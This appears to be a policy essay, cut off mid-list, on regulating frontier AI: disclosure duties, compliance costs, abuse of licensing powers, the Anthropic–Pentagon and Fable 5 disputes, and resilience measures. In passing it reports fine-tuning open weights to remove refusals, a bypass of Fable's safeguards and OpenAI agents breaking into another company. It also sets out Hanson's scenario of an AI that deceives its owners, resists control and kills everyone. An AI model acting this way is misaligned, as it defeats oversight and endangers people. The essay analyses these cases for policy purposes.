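An enforced law that gives every frontier developer the same duties protects the careful ones from the −5 outcome. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which ones must analyse their risks and whether those developers' arguments are adequate. But a badly designed duty spreads the same mistake to every company, whereas companies with different voluntary practices can learn from one another. Enforcement also needs an authority with powers to inspect and punish, which somebody could abuse.

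The Institute for Progress prefers voluntary publication of information about automated AI R&D. It considers the commercial concerns manageable because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably know the general technical facts already. It argues that the public interest in facts about a particular company outweighs their commercial sensitivity. That may be true, but a company that publishes could still lose something that a secretive rival keeps. This disadvantage is probably small enough to pass the fourth criterion, though it gives companies a reason not to take part.

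Compulsory disclosure can penalise companies that test their models carefully. A company that tests thoroughly may discover that its model can help with cyberattacks and have to report this, while a company that ran no tests has nothing to report. Customers may then avoid the first company's model even if the second company's is more dangerous. Even if customers treat silence as a bad sign, they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a result or never looked for one.

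To remove this incentive, a government can require every frontier developer to run the same core tests and protect those that report problems promptly. American pilots can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run programme within ten days. The FRONTIER Act would let AI developers summarise the catastrophic risks of their internal models in confidential reports to the Department of Commerce. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would strengthen protection for employees who report dangers.

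When reports are confidential, outside researchers and the public learn less. Immunity could let a reckless company escape punishment by confessing. Governments can limit that risk by protecting only prompt reports of unintended failures and by leaving victims free to sue.

### Compliance costs and small developers

Some costs of complying with a rule are nearly the same for companies of every size. If a rule required every developer to have a $2 million audit, the audit would cost 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $10 million. The GDPR had a similar effect on small apps, some of which earned too little to justify the cost of complying.

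A fixed cost falls hardest on small companies, careful or not, so it can drive out a small developer that specialises in safe systems while barely affecting a careless large one. Companies that already test thoroughly can also lose out if a law prescribes different tests that make them do the work twice. Officials can instead accept equivalent evidence or, as Anthropic suggests, a single analysis for a broad category of models. They then need enough expertise to judge whether the evidence is equivalent.

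The simplest way to protect small companies is to exempt them, usually by setting a threshold for revenue or for computing power used in training. But this can also exempt dangerous developers. A small company can download a powerful model's published weights and train the model further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Because the original developer paid for the expensive part of the training, the small company may stay below a threshold based on its own spending.

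Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, tested for this danger before publishing the weights of its model Inkling. Clark reports that the company trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, then measured how much they could help with hacking and with biological, chemical and other weapons. It found that they offered no more help than existing open-weight models. The test is a good example of assessing a model by what it can do rather than by who made it. But the conclusion relies on a comparison with competitors' models, so it has the weakness that Williams and colleagues describe.

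A law could make duties depend on risk. Suppose 200 developers each take a screening test that costs $20,000, and only the ten whose models show dangerous abilities then need a $2 million audit. The total is $24 million, compared with $400 million if all 200 needed the audit. But if the test misses dangerous abilities, or developers can train their models to hide them, the law will exempt some of the systems it was meant to catch.

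### Rules that foreign rivals escape

A strict national law can put a whole country in the position of the careful developer who gets −5. The government can apply the law to every company that sells in its market, as the EU did with the GDPR. That covers foreign products but not research inside foreign laboratories, where much of the danger from automated AI R&D would arise.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026, RAND) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the game both countries sabotage each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes each make the rivalry worse. Shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

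No court can fine a superpower, so the penalty for breaking an agreement has to come from the other side's response. Suppose two countries play the game in the table every year, and each would answer one hasty year with haste for ever. Breaking the agreement earns 8 once and then 1 a year, instead of 2 a year. Let *d* be the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's. Care is worthwhile if

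2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 8 + *d*/(1 − *d*),

which requires *d* to be at least 6/7, or about 86%. If cheating stays hidden for two years, *d* has to be at least 93%. Verification therefore helps careful countries even if it can't prevent cheating, because it shortens the time in which cheating pays. The threat fails if one side expects a breakthrough that would settle the contest for good, since it would no longer fear the response.

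Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence they require from developers, to avoid a race to the bottom. A verified agreement would go further, but inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and the technology that might protect them is immature. *Racing to Ruin* also suggests caution about partial verification between countries that hardly trust each other. Partial verification might tempt each country to wait for proof that the other had stopped, yet be too slow to make stopping first worthwhile.

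IFP also wants to extend America's lead over China, mainly by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead follows the same logic, since a country or company with a long lead has time to be careful. But the policy puts China further behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, the follower races until it catches up, which is harmless there because only the most advanced AI system creates danger. A real follower with poor security could cause a catastrophe with a less advanced system. Export controls might therefore make it easier for the United States to be careful and harder for China, which is difficult to reconcile with a criterion that protects careful countries in general.

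### Do strict rules protect incumbents?

Critics of pacing, such as the writer Cory Doctorow, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Careful incumbents have reason to support strict rules because they already employ safety teams and lawyers, so a new duty may cost them little while delaying a newcomer by a year. Williams and colleagues point out that companies adopting safety measures early can also gain more influence over the design of later regulation.

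A penalty for haste is meant to hurt a newcomer whose only advantage is that it skips safety tests, so that harm doesn't count against the rule. Harm to newcomers is a much stronger objection when a careful newcomer has a safe model but can't afford to prove it, or when a rule requires a method that only the incumbents have. The fourth criterion doesn't clearly exclude such rules, because the incumbents who benefit may well be the more cautious companies.

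Government testing could reduce the problem. If CAISI ran the core tests for free and published its methods, a newcomer would not need its own evaluation department. Taxpayers would pay for the testing, and new companies would depend on how quickly and fairly the agency tested their models. Incumbents would have less of a financial advantage but more reason to seek influence over the agency.

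## How could powers over AI be abused, and what limits the danger?

Somebody could abuse an agency's powers to inspect AI developers and punish careless ones. One example, which the Institute for Progress gives in its fifth criterion, is the concentration of power in a few companies. Officials could also use the agency's powers to punish critics or control what people publish, and could keep those powers long after the danger has passed. A safeguard against one of these abuses may not prevent the others.

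### Four ways to abuse a licence

Suppose Congress created a board that had to approve every frontier model before its release.

The developers might come to control the board. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. They succeed because each company has much more at stake than each customer. Suppose slow approvals keep a new competitor off the market for a year, so that five established developers each earn an extra $200 million and 100 million customers each pay $15 more. Customers lose $1.5 billion in total, more than the $1 billion that the developers gain, but each customer loses too little to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile.

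One of Stigler's examples of capture was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted any new major carrier since 1938. Capture isn't always permanent, though. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the board.

Officials could also use the licence to punish a company for its politics by delaying it, without ever refusing it. If a new model would earn $50 million a week, another eight-week round of questions would cost the developer $400 million. Other developers would notice and keep quiet about politics.

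The board could control speech and research through the conditions it attached to a licence. It might approve a chatbot only if the chatbot avoided certain political subjects. It might also decide that publishing a model's weights, or even a paper on how to train one, counts as a release that needs permission. Officials who do this may have no grudge against anyone and may sincerely believe the information is dangerous.

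Finally, a temporary power can become permanent. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew like a ratchet through two world wars and the Depression, expanding in each crisis and then shrinking only part of the way back. Governments can also put old emergency laws to new uses. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act during the First World War, and in 1933 President Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks. If Congress set up the licensing board after a frightening cyberattack, the board might still be approving models long after companies had fixed the flaws that allowed the attack. Later officials would inherit the power. If each of five successive administrations has an independent 10% chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one does is about 41%.

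### How the United States controlled encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the US classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a State Department licence. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their communications from investigators.

The rules also affected people who sold nothing. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him under the arms export law for about three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's code as a printed book, which people could legally send abroad even though they couldn't export the same code on a disk.

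Companies could easily export only weakened encryption products, typically with 40-bit keys, which have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers. The American version of the Netscape browser used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

The Clinton administration also wanted access to encrypted messages inside the country. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and few people bought the chip.

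Lawsuits and commercial pressure led the US government to relax its controls on exporting encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge held that computer code is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the appeals court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls, began letting companies export most strong encryption after a one-time review.

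Software companies had lobbied hard for the change because foreign customers didn't want weakened products. Industry influence can thus protect the public as well as harm it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But the old rules did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak export-grade encryption that their software still supported.

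### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can exclude suppliers that it considers a "supply chain risk". It has normally applied this label to companies tied to foreign adversaries, but in March 2026 it gave the label to Anthropic.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition that gives Anthropic's side of its dispute with the Defense Department. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company two notices of supply chain designation, each under a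 different law. Anthropic argues that he was retaliating against its public statements about AI safety.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's reasons on CNBC in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. He argued that a department whose suppliers develop weapons can't depend on a company with such terms. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two bans Anthropic says it kept.

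Two courts have reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform military functions (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that the second law doesn't require a bad motive on Anthropic's part.

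Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News report.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. Other parts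 of the government may still buy it. Lin's injunction against the other designation also stands (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

The Pentagon has a good argument that a customer needn't buy a product whose terms it dislikes. But it could have ended Anthropic's contract without restricting other companies. The contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. That makes it less believable that Anthropic posed an urgent security threat, though the military may have had no replacement ready.

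Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, but a small developer might have gone bankrupt before any court ruled. The National Law Review warns that the September ruling could let the government use the law against other American companies that restrict government use of their technology. This would put developers who set such limits at a disadvantage, which IFP's fourth criterion is meant to prevent.

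### The suspension of Fable 5

A US government order also led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, required it to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

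The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to a later Anthropic statement in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said that the order gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders can hardly judge the government's case because officials didn't publish it.

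The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", in the words of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). The order lasted 18 days, but the arrangement it led to has no announced end, much as Higgs would predict.

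This case is weaker evidence of retaliation than the Pentagon dispute. The administration disliked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Lutnick addressed a letter easing the controls to another co-founder, according to Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5*. But a way around a model's safeguards is a legitimate concern, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners at first. OpenAI agreed but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

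### When is an intervention extraordinary?

In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three marks of what they call an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
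- It bypasses normal government processes, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention doesn't need all three to be extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. One could apply the marks to the examples so far like this:

| Intervention | Precautionary | Restricts people not responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
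| Encryption controls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Designation of Anthropic | Yes | Doubtful | Partly |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing board created by Congress | Yes | Depends on the harm | No |

The designation is marked "doubtful" because the Pentagon feared something Anthropic itself might do. The licensing board's entry depends on whether the board guards against misuse or accidents. A developer is at most indirectly responsible when a terrorist misuses its model, but it is responsible when its own agents break into another company, as OpenAI's did in July. The second mark is therefore a much weaker objection to limits on dangerous internal research than to limits on what companies may sell.

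Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises their thesis that AI is a normal technology and agrees that its economic effects so far look ordinary. But he asks what follows if they are wrong. AI may soon build its own successors, which cars never did even though they changed the world. The first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage, and dangerous abilities might appear faster than laws could adapt. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he also worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons, and abilities that surprise even the developers. They quote him as writing that an abnormal technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

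Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rules to keep dangerous AI abilities out of circulation would have serious drawbacks and achieve little. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and public models trail the most capable ones by only a few months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict published weights, then restrict ordinary customer access, and finally license each release. When another powerful technology came along, officials would want the same powers over it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, so that society can withstand attacks from any source.

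They ask anyone who supports extraordinary measures to say where those measures would stop, and Thompson's proposals are vague on this point. Their warning that government control will keep growing is less convincing as a prediction, because in their own example of encryption a government gave up most of its controls, although it took most of a decade. They also concede that testing before release can give defenders more time. Whether that time justifies more government power depends on the risk, since a few months may not matter much if AI improves steadily but could matter enormously if Thompson is right about self-improving AI.

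### Safeguards and how they fail

Narrow definitions make it harder to use a law for a purpose that Congress didn't intend. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. In the Anthropic dispute, the law at issue in California concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one at issue in Washington concerns "any person". The broader wording made it easier for the Pentagon to use the second law against an American company.

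Technical definitions can quickly go out of date, however. California's SB 1047 identified frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that this threshold was obsolete before the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released o1, which improves its answers by reasoning longer after training. A training threshold doesn't count that extra reasoning. Congress could let an agency update the threshold, but the agency would then be deciding the extent of its own power.

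A government can also separate the power to gather information from the power to forbid. IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies and advise senior officials. CAISI could not deny a company a licence, so companies would have less reason to court or fear it. But IFP also wants CAISI to inform export control policy, and the Commerce Department used an export control against Fable 5. Information that a company shares for safety could therefore help another official punish it. Congress could restrict how agencies share such information, but this might keep a real warning from someone who could act on it.

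Courts can stop retaliation and censorship, as Lin's ruling shows, but they are slow. Lin ruled almost six months after the designation, and the order against Fable 5 ended after 18 days, before a lawsuit was likely to reach judgment. The main US export control law, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. In the Anthropic case, the majority in Washington treated procedural failings as harmless because a proper procedure wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision, reasoning that makes procedural rules weakest against officials who have already made up their minds.

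An expiry date is meant to keep a temporary power from becoming permanent. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. But Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. When the statute behind the Commerce Department's export controls expired in 1994, President Clinton kept the controls in force by declaring an emergency, and his administration later used those emergency powers to regulate encryption exports. An expiry date works better if only a vote in Congress can extend the power and the law forbids officials from using another power in its place.

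If several people have to agree, one official can't act on a personal grudge. Congress often gives such power to a commission whose members come from both parties and serve fixed terms. This does little to stop an industry from capturing its regulator. The Civil Aeronautics Board had five members and still kept new airlines out. A president might also dismiss members who disagree with him. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect.

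Independent auditors make it harder for a company to hide a danger or for officials to invent one. They are less reliable when the company chooses and pays them, and they would be no better if a hostile official chose them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI, because few people have the skills and many of them have worked for the companies they would examine.

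### Would it be safer to pass no law?

Even after its own models were suspended, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe AI releases, rather than denying it any power over AI because that power could be abused. Anthropic wants the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A government without an AI law can still intervene in AI using other powers. In 2026, US officials used a procurement law and export controls against one developer, and another limited a release at their request. A request is especially hard to challenge because there is no order for a judge to overturn. IFP warns that politicians might go much further after a serious accident.

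Ball is more cautious about legislating early, because a law locks in the assumptions of the people who wrote it. But a reader commenting on his essay points out that waiting is also risky if AI politics becomes angrier in the meantime, as Ball expects. By the time legislators knew what law to write, they might no longer be able to pass it.

A new law doesn't cancel the old ones, which weakens Anthropic's argument. The encryption controls originally rested on an ordinary statute. The law the Pentagon used in Washington was also an ordinary statute, and Anthropic says Hegseth bypassed its rules on advance notice. If Congress created a careful procedure for AI but left the older powers in place, an official could still choose whichever had the fewest limits.

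A new law would therefore help most if it also closed the other routes. For example, it could let the government block a commercial model on safety grounds only with written evidence, a majority vote of a commission, and an order that lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it. In the case of Fable 5, Anthropic could have shown the commission that other models found the same flaws. If officials had stronger evidence they needed to keep secret, they could have shown it to the judge in private. Such a law would still count as new regulatory apparatus under IFP's fifth criterion, but it might leave officials less room for abuse than they have now.

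A law can forbid officials to bypass its procedures, but it still depends on them to obey it. In 1978 Congress made court-supervised procedures the only legal means of wiretapping for intelligence purposes inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised wiretaps outside those procedures. The public learned of them in 2005, because officials who objected had spoken to the *New York Times*. IFP wants better protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and the wiretapping case is a reason to protect government whistleblowers too.

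## What is worth doing even if the feared risks prove unlikely?

Under IFP's third criterion, a policy must cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI R&D never becomes dangerous. Suppose a policy costs K to run, brings benefits B that have nothing to do with dangerous AI, and costs a further L only if the danger appears. If it never appears, the country loses K − B. That loss can stay small for three reasons:

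- The benefits B are large. A hospital with better defences against AI-assisted hackers is also safer from ordinary ones.
- The running cost K is small. A few companies might send an agency a short report every quarter.
- Most of the cost is in L. A company might owe heavy damages, but only after its AI has hurt someone.

### Screening DNA orders

Measures with large side benefits mostly aim at resilience, which RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker needs more than information to make a biological weapon. The attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, which a government can make harder to get without restricting any AI model.

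Synthetic DNA is one such material. Companies make it to order, so someone who wanted to build a virus could buy its genes in pieces instead of finding a sample. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous viruses and toxins. If the software finds a match, a biologist checks who the customer is and why they want the sequence before the company fills or refuses the order.

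Free screening software exists, so most of the cost is staff time. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, the software flags 1% of them, and a biologist spends an hour on each flagged order at $100 an hour. The reviews would cost $100,000 a year, or $1 per order. More sensitive software that flagged 5% would raise the cost to $5 per order and delay more orders from honest customers.

The evidence that screening DNA orders works is mixed. In 2023, researchers at MIT used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. In a more encouraging study, published in *Science* in 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI tools to redesign known toxins and other dangerous proteins, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions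 most likely to still work. The researchers tested this only on computers, but the result suggests that screening can keep up with AI if developers keep updating the software. Screening can't stop a customer who goes to a company that doesn't screen. Direct proof that screening prevents attacks is also unlikely, because such attacks are so rare.

Screening DNA orders has some value even without advanced AI, because the danger of someone building a harmful virus from purchased DNA existed before chatbots could help anyone in a laboratory. By 2017, Canadian scientists had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. But unlike IFP's early-warning system for pathogens, screening does nothing about natural epidemics.

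### Cyber defence for hospitals and utilities

Most of the worthwhile work is routine. A hospital or water company installs software updates promptly, asks staff for a second proof of identity when they log in, keeps backups that an intruder can't reach, and practises working without its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor would add AI-assisted "red-teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

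Past attacks show how much routine security work matters. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released an update against it two months earlier, and Britain's National Audit Office concluded that basic security could have prevented the disruption. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to break into Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. The system they entered through didn't require a second proof of identity. The attack cost Change Healthcare's parent company about $3 billion that year.

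Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that requiring a second proof of identity cuts the risk of account break-ins by more than 99%. Microsoft sells such systems. The figure also covers individual accounts rather than whole hospitals, where an intruder may need only one weak point.

Protecting a whole sector is expensive. Around the end of 2024, the US health department proposed compulsory security measures for organisations that handle electronic patient records, at an estimated cost of about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. The department estimated that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by data breaches by 7% to 16%. That calculation doesn't depend on AI becoming more dangerous. It also leaves out most of the harm to patients. One working paper, *Hacked to Pieces?*, estimates that ransomware attacks on American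 hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about defence because software engineers have been through a similar change before. For years, automated tools have found flaws at a scale that no unaided person can match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. This is good evidence about large software companies but weaker evidence about a small hospital with two computer technicians and a scanner too old to update. There, a tool may find a hundred flaws that nobody has time to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies will be at real risk.

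Resilience could also be worthwhile if AI causes many accidents but no catastrophe. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects this outcome because AI agents are joining systems too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure. He argues that countries should compete for the benefits of AI minus the harm from its accidents. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI at once and gains 10 a year but loses 6 a year to accidents. Another starts two years later, gains the same 10 a year and loses only 3. The second country's total net gain overtakes the first's before the end of the fifth year. Jackson always assumes that AI brings large benefits, so his argument has little bearing on a future in which the technology disappoints. There would still be a strong case for defending hospitals in that future, because ordinary criminals would continue to attack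 them.

### "Radical Optionality"

Other measures would have little use if AI stopped improving, and pass the criterion only if they are cheap. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a programme of this kind. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. An online summary by Winter and Bullock lists five assumptions:

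1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may well arrive within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments act sensibly.
3. Nobody knows how and when it will develop, or how best to govern it.
4. It will have military as well as civilian uses, so governments will eventually have to exercise some control over it.
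5. Governments need so long to build the necessary skills and institutions that waiting for certainty may leave too little time.

The full essay leaves out the second assumption. The argument for building capacity works without it, since someone who expects AI to do more harm than good also wants a competent regulator. But that person has less reason to accept that governments should hold off on strict rules. To justify waiting, Winter and Bullock rely partly on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, and partly on the worry that authoritarian states would continue the research.

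The first proposed measure is to collect information. Companies would publish what they can without revealing trade secrets, and report sensitive details, such as safety test results, confidentially to a federal agency. The Commerce Department proposed requiring such reports under President Biden. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but didn't oppose the idea. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

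They also want federal protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 specifically protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer who notices a danger by chance may not qualify. A federal law could protect anyone who reports a serious danger, even when the developer has broken no law.

For testing, they recommend giving CAISI a permanent legal basis, a wider role and more money. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times CAISI's funding, and they think even Britain spends far too little.

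They would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, because Congress is too slow. SB 1047 had a threshold for computing power and another for training costs, set at $100 million, which became outdated just as quickly. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

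Finally, the government would write voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Companies that depend on those contracts may then have little choice but to comply.

Winter and Bullock say all this would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies", with taxpayers bearing the cost. They leave out wider emergency powers, which could be useful in a crisis, because they fear governments would abuse them.

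### RAND's "Freedom of Action"

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (September 2026) also recommends keeping choices open, but on a much larger scale. It describes seven possible American strategies for superintelligence and argues that each depends on unresolved assumptions and has its own flaw. Committing to one too early or too late would rule out the others.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the seven. The United States could seek dominance over other countries, develop AI jointly with a group that includes China, or prepare society while relying on voluntary commitments and independent testing. It could pursue a verified global moratorium. It could halt its own most advanced work and prevent foreign programmes, by force if necessary. It could build protected settlements in case everything else fails. Or it could speed up and rely on competition to make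 AI safe. The choice depends on five questions:

| Open question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be too dangerous to be worth it? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and using it is more attractive | Restrain it or find other ways to protect people |
| Can people agree to restrain development? | Cooperative strategies are available | Restraint requires coercion |
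| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms |
| Can a government suppress AI programmes at home or abroad? | It can deter dangerous development | Reckless developers can press ahead |

Under RAND's plan, until the answers are clearer, the United States would invest in AI safety, technology for assessing AI capabilities and verifying agreements, modernised security agencies, and the ability of citizens and firms to cope with disruption. Some of this overlaps with Winter and Bullock, who also want regulatory expertise and better information. But their programme mostly prepares a regulator, while RAND wants to prepare the whole country and protect its geopolitical advantage. Clark concludes that the United States would have to spend a lot. An overhaul of the security agencies is too expensive to meet IFP's criterion through low cost, so its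 supporters would have to show that it is worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives.

The options can also conflict. If the United States builds the means to destroy foreign AI programmes, it keeps deterrence available, but China may then refuse to let inspectors see its data centres, and joint development needs such monitoring. Even a government that is delaying its choice has to judge which options matter most.

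*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a more limited RAND proposal, focuses on resilience and on countering hostile military AI rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

### "Foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried than many writers about near-term AI catastrophe, but he wants policies that don't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. In *Foom Liability* he proposes making the owners of AI systems pay unusually high damages for certain kinds of harm. "Foom" is a nickname for runaway self-improvement. In the scenario he has in mind, an AI system finds a secret way to improve itself enormously, and its values change as it grows. Its owners notice nothing until it can resist them, and it then kills everyone.

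Hanson argues that because the worst case requires so many things to go wrong together, near misses, such as an AI system trying and failing to deceive its owners, should be much more common. If near misses are very expensive, owners will work hard to avoid them, and that work should also make the worst case less likely.

Liability would be strict, as it is for dynamite and pet tigers, so a victim wouldn't have to prove that the owner had been careless. The owner would owe

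D = (M + H) × Fᴺ,

where H is the harm to the victims, and M (above 0) and F (above 1) are numbers that the government chooses. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
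- it fought its owner for control of itself;
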